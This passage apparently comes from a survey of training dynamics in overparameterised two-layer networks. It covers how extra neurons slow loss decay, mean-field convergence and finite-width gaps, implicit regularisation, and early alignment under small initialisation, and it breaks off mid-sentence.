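The slowdown also occurs with ReLU neurons, but with a different power of t. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) studies a teacher with one ReLU neuron, whose weights are v. The student has m ReLU neurons, with every output weight fixed at 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the loss is half the expected squared error, and training starts from very small random weights.

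Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2020 that the loss decays exponentially when the student has one neuron. Xu and Du prove that it decays as t⁻³ when the student has two or more. They prove the upper bound for gradient descent with a small step size and the lower bound for gradient flow, both with high probability over the random initialisation.

The proof of the upper bound divides training into three phases. In the first, the student's neurons are so short that they barely affect one another's gradients. The teacher's output turns each neuron towards v, so its angle to v becomes small while its length remains small.

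In the second phase, the aligned neurons grow together. Let H be the length of v minus the combined length of the student's neurons along v. Each of the m neurons grows at a rate of about H/2, so H shrinks like exp(−mt/2). This phase is shorter for wider students, but only because the student is a plain sum of its neurons. Under mean-field scaling, with time sped up by a factor of m, H would shrink like exp(−t/2) at every width.

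The third phase begins when the total length of the neurons is nearly right but they still point in slightly different directions. Xu and Du show that in this phase the length of the gradient is at least a constant times L^(2/3), where L is the loss. Under gradient flow, L falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so dL/dt is at most a negative constant times L^(4/3), and L falls at least as fast as t⁻³. The bound also limits how far the neurons travel. If the gradient shrinks like t⁻², its integral over all time is finite, and the neurons stay away from zero length, where the loss is not smooth. An earlier bound by Zhou and colleagues, with L in place of L^(2/3), gave only a rate of 1/t. The corresponding integral is infinite, so that bound would not have limited the distance.

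### Why differences between neurons persist

A student with two neurons placed symmetrically on either side of v shows why the third phase is slow. Suppose each neuron makes a small angle θ with v and the two weight vectors add up to v. The student's output is exactly right on inputs where both neurons are on. It is also right where both are off, because the teacher is off there too. Errors occur only on inputs where exactly one neuron is on. These make up a fraction of about 2θ/π of all inputs, and the errors on them are proportional to θ.

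The expected squared error is therefore of order θ³. The gradient that pulls the neurons together comes from the same small set of inputs, so it is of order θ². With the constants included,

dθ/dt ≈ −θ²/π, so θ ≈ π/t and L ≈ (π²/6)|v|²/t³.

A single student neuron has no second neuron to compensate for its tilt. Tilting it by θ causes errors of order θ on about half of all inputs, and the gradient is also of order θ, so the tilt decays like exp(−t/2).

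Two identical student neurons tilted in the same direction behave like one neuron, so their common tilt also disappears exponentially, while the difference between neurons lasts. The table compares the cases, where δ is the size of the remaining sideways component.

| Student | Output error | Loss | Gradient | Late loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron | δ on half of the inputs | δ² | δ | exponential |
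| Several ReLU neurons | δ on a fraction δ of the inputs | δ³ | δ² | t⁻³ |
| More quadratic neurons than the teacher | δ² on most inputs | δ⁴ | δ³ | t⁻² |

The loss decays exponentially, without the slowdown, if all student neurons start parallel to v or all start identical, so a lower bound for typical starts has to exclude these cases. Xu and Du take the component of each neuron perpendicular to v and sum the distances between these components over all pairs. They show that this sum can shrink no faster than 1/t, and that the loss is at least a constant times the sum's cube.

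The argument requires the perpendicular parts to point in different directions throughout training. Random starting weights ensure this at the start with probability one. Xu and Du prove that gradient flow then pushes these parts further apart in direction whenever the largest angle between any two is below 90 degrees. Identical neurons are therefore an unstable special case, since even the smallest difference in direction between them grows.

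The upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on time but not on width. The upper bound grows like m⁴ and the lower bound shrinks like m⁻¹⁷, so the theorems don't establish whether a student with 100 neurons is slower than one with two. The theorems also require the length of the starting weights, relative to |v|, to be at most of order m⁻⁴²²⁶, or about 10⁻¹²⁷² for two neurons. This condition seems to be needed only for the proof. In Xu and Du's experiments, |v| is 1 and the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the loss still approaches a t⁻³ decay for every tested width above one.

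They also mention simulations by Richert and colleagues with another activation, the error function, in which the loss fell roughly like t⁻².

### Lower bounds and remedies in matrix sensing

For quadratic neurons, Martin and colleagues proved only that the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t². They believe it falls no faster, and in their simulations t² times the loss stayed bounded. Work on matrix sensing provides a matching lower bound for the loss without the trace term. Matrix sensing is the task of recovering an unknown low-rank matrix from weighted sums of its entries, and a quadratic teacher's output x·Z*x is one such sum.

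Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, consider an unknown symmetric matrix Z* with no negative eigenvalues. The model is WWᵀ, where W has m columns, and the columns start as small random vectors whose size is proportional to α. If m exceeds the rank of Z*, then after an initial period

‖WWᵀ − Z*‖² ≥ (α²/t)²,

where t counts steps of gradient descent. Earlier results by other researchers imply an upper bound of order 1/t². If m equals the rank, the error decays exponentially.

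They restore exponential decay by using two separate matrices, F and G, and modelling the unknown matrix as FGᵀ. Each neuron then multiplies two different projections of the input instead of squaring one, which doubles the number of parameters. The decay is exponential because of the imbalance between the factors, the same conserved quantity that sets the decay rate in two-layer linear networks. Along an unneeded direction, let the factors have sizes f and g, so that the error is fg. The error then decays at the rate f² + g², while f² − g² stays constant. If f and g are equal, this rate goes to zero with the error, but otherwise it never falls below |f² − g²|.

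The gain depends on the initialisation scale α. The imbalance is of order α², so Xiong and colleagues obtain a squared error that decays like exp(−cα²t), for some constant c. With α = 0.01, the rate is of order 10⁻⁴, and the advantage over the symmetric model appears only after thousands of units of time. They show in a special case that this dependence on α is unavoidable. To remove it, they modify a single step of gradient descent, transforming the factors once they are close to a solution so that the imbalance becomes much larger. From then on, the decay rate no longer depends on α.

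Zhang and colleagues proposed another remedy, which keeps the symmetric model but changes the gradient. Their method, preconditioned gradient descent, takes larger steps along directions in which the weights are small. For example, dividing the velocity −4z² by z gives −4z, so z decays exponentially. The slowdown therefore depends on both the model and the training method. Adding columns to W slows gradient descent, while adding a second factor speeds it up, although both add parameters.

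### A faster start and a slower finish

The opposite finding, that extra student neurons speed up training, comes from almost the same model. In *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration*, Wang and Abernethy (2020) use quadratic neurons, a teacher with one neuron, Gaussian inputs and squared loss. They trained students with 1, 3 and 10 neurons on 200 examples with 10 input dimensions. Every student's error stayed nearly constant at first and then fell quickly. This plateau was shorter for students with more neurons, in both training and test error.

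A larger effective step size does not explain the result. Wang and Abernethy tried ten step sizes between 0.001 and 1. For every width, steps of 0.3 or more did not bring the error to zero, and 0.2 was about the best choice. The larger students left the plateau sooner at 0.2 as well.

Wang and Abernethy's explanation is that small neurons grow almost independently. If the teacher's weight vector has length one, each student neuron's component along it grows like exp(3t), while its other components grow only like exp(t). With K student neurons, the sum of their squared projections on the teacher starts about K times as large as with one neuron, so it reaches any given size earlier by about (ln K)/6. For ten neurons this is 0.38 units of time, or about 380 iterations at a step size of 0.001. By the same estimate, a single neuron's plateau lasts about 1,900 iterations, so ten neurons shorten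 it by about a fifth. The derivation relies on approximations that Wang and Abernethy checked in experiments but did not prove.

Much of this head start comes from the choice of starting weights. The output is a plain sum over the neurons, and every neuron starts at the same typical size whatever the width, so a student with ten neurons starts with a matrix Z about ten times as large as that of a student with one. If the starting weights shrank with width like 1/√K, this factor would disappear. A smaller advantage would remain on average, because a single neuron may start almost perpendicular to the teacher, while ten neurons are unlikely to all do so.

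Wang and Abernethy also state a lemma that a student of any width converges exponentially once it is close to a solution. The lemma is wrong for students with more than one neuron, so it does not contradict the 1/t² tail. If the first student neuron equals the teacher's neuron and the second is perpendicular to it with a small length ε, their formula gives a gradient for the second neuron of 3ε² times that neuron. Its relative rate of decay is therefore 3ε², which goes to zero as the neuron shrinks. The proof uses a lower bound on the curvature of the loss that holds in all directions only if the student has a single neuron.

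Their experiments are nevertheless compatible with a slow tail. In the population equations for the student with ten neurons, the tail begins at a loss of roughly 10⁻⁴, several thousand times smaller than the initial loss of 0.75, so a plot on a linear scale would not show it.

A calculation without the trace term shows both effects in one model. The model has ten input dimensions, a teacher with one neuron and μ = 1, and a student that is a plain sum of neurons whose starting weights have variance 10⁻⁶. A student with one neuron typically starts with a squared projection of 10⁻⁶ on the teacher. With 1,000 neurons, all ten eigenvalues of Z start near 0.001.

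| Time | Loss with 1 neuron | Loss with 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.000023 |
| 4 | 0.0051 | 0.0000044 |
| 5 | 0.0000021 | 0.0000043 |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0000042 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.00000018 |

The wide student reaches a loss of 0.01 sooner than the single neuron, at time 2.2 compared with 3.9. But it takes much longer to reach 10⁻⁶, getting there at time 280, compared with 5.1 for the single neuron.

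Smaller starting weights make the tail matter less. Without the trace term, an unneeded eigenvalue never rises above its starting value z(0), so it contributes at most ½z(0)² to the loss. If the starting variance were a hundred times smaller, the wide student's loss would level off near 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, but the plateau would last about 1.2 units of time longer.

### Finite data and widths that grow with the dimension

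With a finite training set and noisy targets, many matrices Z may fit the data, which again raises the question of which one the student learns. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies this case in the limit of large input dimension d. The widths of the student and teacher grow in proportion to d, and the number of examples n grows like d². Each neuron outputs its squared response minus the average of that square, which removes the trace term from the population loss.

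They add an explicit penalty λ·tr Z, which is equivalent to penalising the squared weights. In the population limit, each eigenvalue of Z then obeys

dz/dt = 4z(μ − λ − z).

Along an unneeded direction, z now decays at least as fast as exp(−4λt), so the penalty removes the flat directions. But it also biases the result, since eigenvalues along the teacher's directions end at μ − λ, or at zero if μ is below λ.

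For finite data, the analysis uses methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. It assumes that the distant past stops affecting the training dynamics, and it replaces the measurements x·Zx with Gaussian ones. Simulations with d = 100 agree closely with the predicted final error and eigenvalues of Z.

The solution that gradient flow selects can be computed by adding a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise to the teacher's matrix Z* and subtracting a number q from every eigenvalue of the result. The m largest eigenvalues are kept if they are positive, and the rest are set to zero. The noise is stronger when there are fewer examples or noisier targets, and q depends on the penalty. Suppose the noisy matrix has eigenvalues 3.1, 1.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3, and q is 0.5. A student with three or more neurons ends with eigenvalues 2.6, 1.4 and 0.1, while a student with two neurons keeps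 only 2.6 and 1.4.

Width therefore stops affecting the selected solution above a threshold, which is the number of eigenvalues that remain positive after the subtraction. Above this threshold, gradient flow finds the matrix that minimises the penalised loss among all symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. Martin and colleagues (2026) find that the threshold can be well below the input dimension. A stronger penalty lowers it, because penalising the trace favours low-rank matrices. Noise in the targets tends to raise it, because the student uses more directions to fit the noise.

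Extra neurons also speed up the end of training here, unlike in the results without a penalty. In the limit of large d, the squared distance to the final solution, divided by d, falls like t⁻³ above the threshold and only like t⁻¹ below it.

Counting eigenvalues suggests where these powers come from. Above the threshold, the slow directions are those whose shifted eigenvalue is close to zero. At time t, about 1/t of the directions have not settled, and the squared error in each is about 1/t², which gives t⁻³. Below the threshold, the student has too few neurons for all the positive eigenvalues and can keep only the largest. Directions just above and just below the cut-off have nearly equal eigenvalues, so they take a long time to separate. About 1/t of the directions are again unsettled, but the error in each is of fixed size, which gives t⁻¹. At any finite d, convergence is eventually exponential,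 but a few directions take longer and longer to converge as d grows.

These results describe explicit regularisation and may not extend to training without a penalty. Martin and colleagues (2026) also let λ shrink to zero after training has converged. If there are few enough examples for the student to fit all the targets exactly, even a vanishing penalty affects which solution it reaches, and gradient flow with no penalty gives a different error on new data. With more examples, the solution in this limit behaves as if it minimised the loss alone.

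## Wide networks whose neurons move: the mean-field limit

For students with quadratic neurons under mean-field scaling, the matrix Z determines the whole course of training at any width. For ReLU and most other activations, the distribution of the network's neurons determines it instead, and no matrix of fixed size does.

### A network as a distribution of neurons

Write w = (a, b) for all the weights of one neuron and ψ(w, x) = aσ(b·x) for its contribution at the input x. Under mean-field scaling, the output f(x) is the average of ψ(w_j, x) over the neurons. It depends only on which weight vectors occur and how often, which is the distribution μ of neurons over the space of possible weights. A network of width m has a distribution with m equal lumps. An infinitely wide network can have any distribution μ, and it computes

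f(x) = ∫ ψ(w, x) dμ(w).

If time runs m times as fast, gradient flow moves neuron j at the velocity

dw_j/dt = Σ_i r_i(t) ∇ψ(w_j, x_i) = −∇J_t(w_j), where J_t(w) = −Σ_i r_i(t) ψ(w, x_i).

The factor m from rescaling time cancels the factor 1/m from the output. Neurons affect one another only through the residual, so they all move downhill on the same landscape J_t, which changes as the residual does. J_t(w) is also the rate at which the loss would change if we added a small quantity of neurons with weights w, so adding them where J_t(w) is negative would lower the loss.

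The distribution of neurons then follows the continuity equation,

∂μ_t/∂t = div(μ_t ∇J_t),

which expresses that neurons move but never appear or vanish. Mathematicians call this motion a Wasserstein gradient flow. In each short time interval, the flow lowers the loss as steeply as possible for the Wasserstein distance that it covers, which here measures how far the neurons move.

The residual still obeys dr/dt = −K_t r. But the neurons' motion changes the tangent kernel K_t even at infinite width, so its initial eigenvalues do not determine how fast the residual decays.

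The squared loss is convex in μ. Mixing the neurons of two networks in equal parts gives a network that computes the average of their functions, and its loss is at most the average of their losses. Gradient flow cannot use this convexity directly because it has to move neurons continuously, so it can stop at a distribution that is not optimal. For example, if all weights of a ReLU network are zero, every neuron's gradient is zero and the neurons do not move.

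### Convergence without a rate

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, found conditions under which an infinitely wide network avoids all such traps. Their main theorem concerns neurons that are homogeneous of degree two, meaning that doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its contribution by four. ReLU neurons have this property when both layers are trained. The starting distribution must surround the origin, so that every path from a small sphere around zero to a larger one meets some neurons. If the flow also converges in Wasserstein distance, its limit has the lowest loss that any distribution of neurons can achieve.

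The proof compares two conditions. At a stationary distribution, the slope of J is zero wherever there are neurons. At an optimal distribution, J is also nowhere negative, including places without neurons. Suppose that the flow converges to a distribution that is stationary but not optimal, so that J is negative in some directions. A neuron of length ℓ pointing in the direction η changes its length at the rate

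dℓ/dt = −2ℓ J_t(η).

Neurons in those directions therefore grow exponentially. At the edge of the set of directions where J lies below some negative level, J increases outwards, so neurons move inwards and cannot leave the set. The set always contains some neurons, because the initial distribution covers every direction and the flow deforms it continuously. These neurons grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the distribution converges.

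A finite network cannot satisfy the condition on the initialisation, since finitely many points cannot surround the origin in two or more dimensions. The theorem also assumes that ψ is differentiable and satisfies a technical regularity condition, which ensures that a suitable level of J exists. ReLU is not differentiable at zero, so Chizat and Bach treat a modified parametrisation in which each input weight is the signed square of a trained number and the output signs are fixed. Bach and Chizat add that a similar result holds for the usual parametrisation under stronger assumptions on the data and the initialisation.

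The theorem also assumes that the flow converges. Chizat and Bach consider non-convergence unexpected, but they could not rule it out. The proof gives no bound on the loss at a given t, because the contradiction arises after an unspecified time.

For bounded activations such as the sigmoid, only the output weight scales a neuron's contribution. Chizat and Bach prove a second version of their result for this case, in which the output weights start at zero and the input weights start spread over their whole space. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends the argument to activations without an exact scaling law, such as GELU and SiLU, which are smooth and resemble ReLU only for large inputs. It also covers networks with several outputs, as well as a single attention layer in which attention heads take the place of neurons.

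Petit and colleagues construct an escape region for every distribution that is not optimal. Neurons that start in this region grow without limit whenever the flow stays close to that distribution, so the flow cannot converge to it. The initial distribution must cover the whole weight space, as a Gaussian does. The proof still assumes that the flow converges, and it gives no rate.

Experiments suggest that a modest number of surplus neurons is often enough to learn the target. Bach and Chizat used ReLU teacher networks with 10 neurons and 100-dimensional inputs to generate targets, then trained student networks of various widths on fresh examples. Each run took 10,000 steps with 100 examples per step, and counted as a success if the final expected squared error was below 0.001. They ran 30 random repetitions at each width, and the share of successes rose quickly towards one as the width increased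 beyond 10. With two-dimensional inputs and a four-neuron teacher, a student with five neurons failed to recover the teacher, while students with 20, 100 and 1,000 neurons succeeded.

Bach and Chizat attribute the failures to local minima. Since every run had the same number of steps, a slow run would also count as a failure. The two-dimensional run with 20 neurons is more puzzling, because it succeeded at a width far too small for the theorem to apply. They list explaining such cases as an open question.

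### Width first or time first

A finite network starts with m neurons drawn independently from the initial distribution μ₀. Its initial output differs from that of the infinitely wide network by about 1/√m, so the squared gap is about 1/m. During training the neurons influence one another through the residual, so they stop being independent. Probability theorists call it "propagation of chaos" when the neurons nevertheless stay almost independent. The weak form of this property concerns only quantities such as the output.

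The standard estimate follows each neuron and compares it with a twin that starts at the same place but moves as it would in the infinitely wide network. If neighbouring neurons can separate at a relative rate of at most Λ/2, the squared gap at time t is at most of order

exp(Λt)/m,

with a factor that depends on the input dimension. For Λ = 1 and a million neurons, ignoring that factor, the bound exceeds 1 after a time of about 14. Keeping it below 0.01 until t = 100 would take more than 10⁴⁵ neurons. A loss that decays like t⁻³ needs about that long to fall to a millionth, so the estimate is useless for long training.

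This estimate is too weak to settle whether the order of the limits in width m and time t matters. For a fixed time, the finite network approaches the infinite one as m grows, and one can then let t go to infinity. In practice, people train a network of fixed width for a long time, which takes the limits in the opposite order. The two orders can give different results. Suppose that a quantity z obeys dz/dt = z(1 − z) and starts at 1/√m in a finite network and at 0 in the infinite one. In the infinite network z stays at 0, which is an unstable equilibrium, and at any fixed time the finite network's z tends to 0 as m grows. But in every finite network z eventually approaches 1, and with a million neurons it reaches one half at t ≈ 6.9.

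Chizat and Bach show that, under the conditions of their theorem, the order in which width and time go to infinity doesn't matter for the loss. At some time T, the infinite network's loss is almost optimal, and a wide enough finite network has nearly the same loss at T. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the finite network's loss stays at least that low afterwards. Width and time can therefore go to infinity together, at any relative speed. But the argument doesn't give a useful value for the required width, because the only general estimate for the gap between the two networks at T grows exponentially with T.

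Earlier work had controlled the gap over long times in other ways. Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues showed in 2020 that m times the squared gap stays bounded in a time-averaged sense if one takes the width to infinity first and the loss decays like t⁻⁴. Their result does not cover a network of fixed width after long training. Another line of work adds random noise to the gradient, which makes the effects of small disturbances to the neurons fade. Suzuki, Nitanda and Wu used this to prove that the gap is of order 1/m for all time. However, reaching a small loss generally requires reducing the noise gradually, and the training time needed can then grow exponentially.

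### A gap that stays small for all time

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, obtain a bound for all times without noise. Write 𝓛(t) for the infinitely wide network's expected squared error at time t, above the lowest error that any function could achieve. Their condition is that

S = ∫ √𝓛(t) dt

is finite, where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Since √𝓛 is the length of the residual, averaged over inputs, S measures the total amount of residual over the whole of training. If S is finite and the width is at least the input dimension d, the squared gap between the finite and infinite networks is, with high probability, at most of order

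exp(4CS)·(d/m)^(1/3)

at every time t, up to logarithmic factors and powers of C and S. The constant C depends on the activation and the data.

A faster decay makes the bound shrink faster as m grows. If 𝓛(t) decays like t⁻ᶜ with c above 2, then S is finite and the squared gap is at most of order m^(−min(1, c/6)), with factors that are polynomial in d if S grows no faster than log d. The last column of the table shows how many times wider the network must be to reduce the bound tenfold.

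| Decay of the infinite-width loss | Bound on the squared gap | Increase in width |
|---|---|---|
| slower than t⁻² | none known | – |
| t⁻² | m^(−1/8) at best | 100,000,000 |
| t⁻³ | m^(−1/2) | 100 |
| t⁻⁴ | m^(−2/3) | 32 |
| t⁻⁶ or faster | m⁻¹ | 10 |

At exactly t⁻², the integral S diverges like log t, but Glasgow and Bruna show that a modified argument still works and gives the exponent 1/(3 + 5C), which is at most 1/8 because C is at least 1. For c just above 2, the exponent is close to 1/3, but the constant in front grows without limit as c approaches 2.

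These constants are enormous in general. Even with C = 1 and no initial plateau, the explicit bound for a t⁻³ decay falls below 1 only when the network has more than about 10³⁴ neurons per input dimension. The theorem therefore shows how the gap scales with width, but doesn't give a practical width.

The result extends to training on n random examples with a finite step size η. The bound then shrinks like a power of the smallest of m, n and 1/η. If S grows no faster than log d, the numbers of neurons, examples and steps needed to reach a loss of ε are at most polynomial in d and 1/ε. This condition on S allows an initial plateau of length of order log d.

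### How a shrinking residual stops errors from accumulating

The proof again pairs each neuron with a twin in the infinite network. Let Δ be the vector of all displacements between neurons and their twins. To leading order,

dΔ/dt = DΔ − HΔ − β.

The term DΔ describes how a displaced neuron drifts away from its twin. A neuron's velocity is a sum weighted by the residual, so when the residual is small, all velocities are small and neighbouring neurons separate slowly. Glasgow and Bruna show that D is at most C√𝓛(t), so over all of training it amplifies a displacement by at most exp(CS). The standard estimate uses a constant rate, which gives a factor that grows without bound. For a loss of (1 + t)⁻³, S is 2 and the amplification is at most exp(2C).

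The term HΔ counteracts displacements that change the output. If the displaced neurons raise the output too much, the residual falls, which moves them back. H has no negative eigenvalues, so this term never increases the total displacement.

The remaining term β is a forcing of order 1/√m that arises because m random neurons only approximate the distribution. It does not vanish at the end of training, so a simple bound on the displacement is exp(CS)·t/√m, which still grows with time.

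This growth may be real, but it need not affect the output. Take a single direction in which H has the eigenvalue λ, so that the displacement X changes the output by √λ·X. The push β acts through the output as well, so along this direction it has a size of about ε√λ, where ε is the initial sampling error in the output. Ignoring DΔ, the displacement obeys

dX/dt = −λX + ε√λ

and approaches ε/√λ. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 10⁻⁶, X approaches 10, while the output error √λ·X never exceeds 0.01. Neurons can thus end far from their twins in directions that hardly matter for the output. This is why the theorem bounds the gap between the functions and not the Wasserstein distance between the neurons.

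The leading-order equation omits terms of higher order in Δ, which Glasgow and Bruna can control only up to a time of about m^(1/6). For later times they use the fact that gradient flow never increases the loss. Both networks are close to the target at time m^(1/6) and stay close to it afterwards, so they also stay close to each other. The squared gap at late times is therefore of the same order as the loss at time m^(1/6), which is m^(−c/6) if the loss decays as t⁻ᶜ. The bound cannot fall below the sampling error, which is of order 1/m, and it reaches that level at c = 6.

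The theorem assumes fixed output weights and a smooth activation, such as a smoothed ReLU. Glasgow and Bruna expect it to hold when both layers train, but they have not checked every detail.

The gap in the theorem is an average over the inputs on which the loss is defined. If the loss averages over the whole input distribution, a small gap means the two networks give similar outputs on typical new inputs. If the loss covers only a fixed training set, the theorem controls the gap only at the training inputs. At infinite width, a finite S still guarantees a fully trained function at all inputs, since each neuron moves at most a distance CS. But the theorem does not show that fully trained finite networks approach this function away from the training data.

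### When the loss decays fast enough

The condition on S concerns the infinitely wide network, whose decay rate is hard to establish. The t⁻³ tail for a ReLU student of a single neuron would satisfy the condition, and the t⁻² tail for quadratic neurons would be borderline. However, neither tail comes from a network that meets all the theorem's assumptions.

Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, prove decay rates for a family of related flows. In their main model, neurons move on a torus, a space that wraps around in every direction, and the loss measures the difference between the distribution of neurons and a target distribution. A parameter s above 1 sets how strongly the loss suppresses fine detail. Near a uniform target, the component of the difference with frequency k shrinks like

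exp(−t/(2πk)^(2s−2)).

For s = 2, a component with frequency 10 therefore takes 100 times as long to shrink as one with frequency 1. Each component decays exponentially, but the sum over all frequencies decays like a power of t. If the starting density has γ derivatives (in a mean-square sense) and the target has γ + s, the loss falls at least as fast as

t^(−(γ+s)/(s−1)).

For s = 2 and γ = 1 this is t⁻³. Smoother initial distributions contain less fine detail, so their loss falls faster. No better exponent can be guaranteed from the smoothness of the initial distribution alone.

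The theorem holds only if the flow starts close to the target and both densities are positive everywhere. Chizat and colleagues (2026) also prove a polynomial rate near the target for infinitely wide ReLU networks. These results do not cover a teacher with finitely many neurons, because its distribution is concentrated on isolated points.

Glasgow and Bruna tested whether S is finite by training ReLU networks with 32,768 neurons, as a substitute for infinite width, on four targets that depend on a single input coordinate. The targets had increasing smoothness, with γ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 8. With two-dimensional inputs, the integral of √𝓛 kept growing up to the final time of 512 for the roughest target, but levelled off for the other three. This agrees with the theoretical rate of t^(−(γ+1)) for a closely related problem, which is exactly t⁻² for γ = 1. With 128-dimensional inputs, the integral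 levelled off for all four targets, at higher values for the rougher ones.

They also simulated the distribution itself on a grid, for neurons on a sphere in three dimensions. The loss seemed to decay fast enough to meet the theorem's condition for smooth target distributions but too slowly for a singular one, although it still approached zero. The evidence is limited because a finite run cannot prove that an infinite integral converges, and ReLU does not satisfy the theorem's smoothness conditions. The experiments also test the theorem's condition, not how the gap depends on width.

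Nobody knows whether the gap stays small when the loss decays more slowly than t⁻². Glasgow and Bruna neither prove that it does under weaker conditions nor give a counterexample. They note that the losses of many real tasks decay more slowly than t⁻², so the question matters in practice.

Negative results limit what such a theorem could achieve. Safran and Shamir found that the loss of some ReLU students has strict local minima even though it averages over all inputs. A finite student that starts near one of these minima stays there, which is one reason Chizat and colleagues (2026) suspect that a convergence rate may hold only near the target. Goel and colleagues proved in 2020 that gradient descent cannot learn some networks with one hidden layer in polynomial time. This is compatible with Glasgow and Bruna's theorem if S is large for such targets, since their bound grows exponentially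 with S.

### Which function the moving neurons select

When many distributions of neurons fit a finite training set, Chizat and Bach's theorem guarantees that if the flow converges, its limit is one of them, but does not determine which one. For classification with the logistic loss, the solution can be described in terms of a norm. For squared loss, a natural guess is that gradient flow converges to the interpolating parameters with the smallest Euclidean norm, or to those closest to the starting point. The second guess is correct for random features, where the outputs are linear in the trained weights.

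*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once features change during training, gradient flow without a penalty generally reaches neither the interpolating parameters closest to its starting point θ₀ nor those with the smallest norm. Adding a penalty λ|θ − θ₀|² to the loss and letting λ shrink to zero makes the minimiser approach the closest parameters, while the penalty λ|θ|² leads to those with the smallest norm.

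Their smallest example is the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x with the single training example x = 1 and target 1. All interpolating parameters give the same function, but they can give different functions if we add a second input that is zero in the training example, so that f(x) = θ₂(θ₁x₁ + zx₂). Starting from θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0 and z = 1, gradient flow keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant, as in the two-layer linear networks above, and never changes z.

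| Solution | θ₁ | θ₂ | z | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Interpolator closest to the start | 1.38 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Interpolator with the smallest norm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three fit the training example exactly, but they disagree on every input with a nonzero x₂. They differ because gradient flow follows a curved path, while the penalty pulls the parameters straight back toward their starting point. With a tiny λ, training first approaches the gradient-flow solution and then drifts slowly along the set of interpolating parameters. This drift can change predictions on new inputs while hardly changing the training error.

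Whittle and colleagues' theorem concerns finite networks with smooth activations and assumes that the tangent kernel's eigenvalues stay between positive bounds near the interpolating parameters. Under this assumption, the training error decays exponentially. They state the theorem without exceptions, but symmetric starts can be exceptions. In the model θ₁θ₂x, for example, gradient flow from (0.5, 0.5) goes straight to (1, 1), which is the closest interpolator and also one of those with the smallest norm. How the result behaves as the width goes to infinity remains open.

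One proposed replacement is a penalty called geodesic ridge. It uses a curved surface of parameters that contains the gradient-flow path, and measures the squared distance from the initial parameters along that surface. For parameters off the surface, it adds the squared distance to the point on the surface with the same training outputs, measured along parameters that share those outputs. As the penalty's strength goes to zero, the minimiser of the penalised loss approaches the gradient-flow solution. In a linear model the surface is flat, and the penalty reduces to |θ − θ₀|².

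This explains which penalty is compatible with gradient flow, but it predicts less than the minimum-norm formula for a fixed kernel. Whittle and colleagues define the surface as a set of parameters from which gradient flow reaches the same interpolator as from θ₀, so we need to know where gradient flow ends before we can write down the penalty that selects this endpoint.

Computing distances along the surface is also impractical for large networks. Whittle and colleagues replace them with the squared length of the training path, which they call arc ridge. It requires storing only one running total, and under exact gradient flow it has the same effect as early stopping. They tested it on two pretrained networks, one adapted to estimate people's ages from photographs and the other to predict the scores of written reviews. Strong versions of the two Euclidean penalties increased test error sharply,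 while strong arc ridge increased it only mildly. With weak penalties and early stopping, all three methods performed about equally well.

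## ReLU networks started close to zero

When a network's neurons move during training, there is generally no formula for the function that gradient flow selects. An exception is a two-layer ReLU network that starts with very small weights and trains on mutually perpendicular inputs. We can follow every neuron in this case, and so separate the width needed to fit the data from the effect of width on which fitting function the network learns. We call the network overparameterised if it is wide enough to fit the data, which takes only about log n neurons.

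The network is a plain sum of m neurons, and the inputs have length one. Each neuron's input weights start in a random direction with length ε, and its output weight starts at ε or −ε with equal probability. Papers on this setting usually divide the loss by n, which slows training by a factor of n. The times below are for the undivided loss unless stated otherwise.

### Neurons turn before they grow

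Write the input weights of neuron j as b_j = ℓ_j u_j, where ℓ_j is their length and u_j their direction. Gradient flow conserves a_j² − |b_j|², much as it conserves the imbalance in two-layer linear networks. The output weight therefore stays at ℓ_j or −ℓ_j and never changes sign. For a neuron with a positive output weight,

dℓ_j/dt = ℓ_j (u_j·G_j) and du_j/dt = G_j − (u_j·G_j) u_j,

where G_j is the sum of r_i x_i over the training inputs at which the neuron is on.

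The second equation does not contain ℓ_j, so a neuron's length does not affect how fast it turns. But its length has to grow by a factor of about 1/ε before the neuron affects the output. Neurons therefore turn towards a few directions while they are still tiny. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly described this effect, known as early alignment, in 2018. As Chou and colleagues explain, the analysis treats the network's outputs as zero during this phase, so the residual equals the vector of targets.

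With perpendicular inputs, the directions are easy to find. The product b_j·x_i changes at the rate a_j r_i while the neuron is on at x_i, and does not change while it is off. A neuron that is off at an input therefore stays off there for good. A neuron with a positive output weight soon switches off at inputs with negative targets. Let S_j be the set of examples with positive targets at which it was on at the start. The neuron turns towards

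D_j = the sum of y_i x_i over S_j.

Each example with a positive target belongs to S_j with probability ½. For neurons with negative output weights, the same holds with the signs reversed.

*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) bounds how long this phase lasts for more general inputs. Under mild conditions on the data, neurons that do not start almost opposite to their pull are aligned by time κ·ln(1/ε)/D_max, where κ can be any constant below ⅓ and D_max is the strongest pull on any neuron at the start. If the starting lengths shrink like 1/√m, the constants do not depend on width, so the result also holds for infinitely wide networks.

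### Plateaus and jumps

Once aligned, neuron j grows like ε·exp(|D_j|t), where |D_j|² is the sum of the squared targets in S_j. It reaches ordinary size at a time of about

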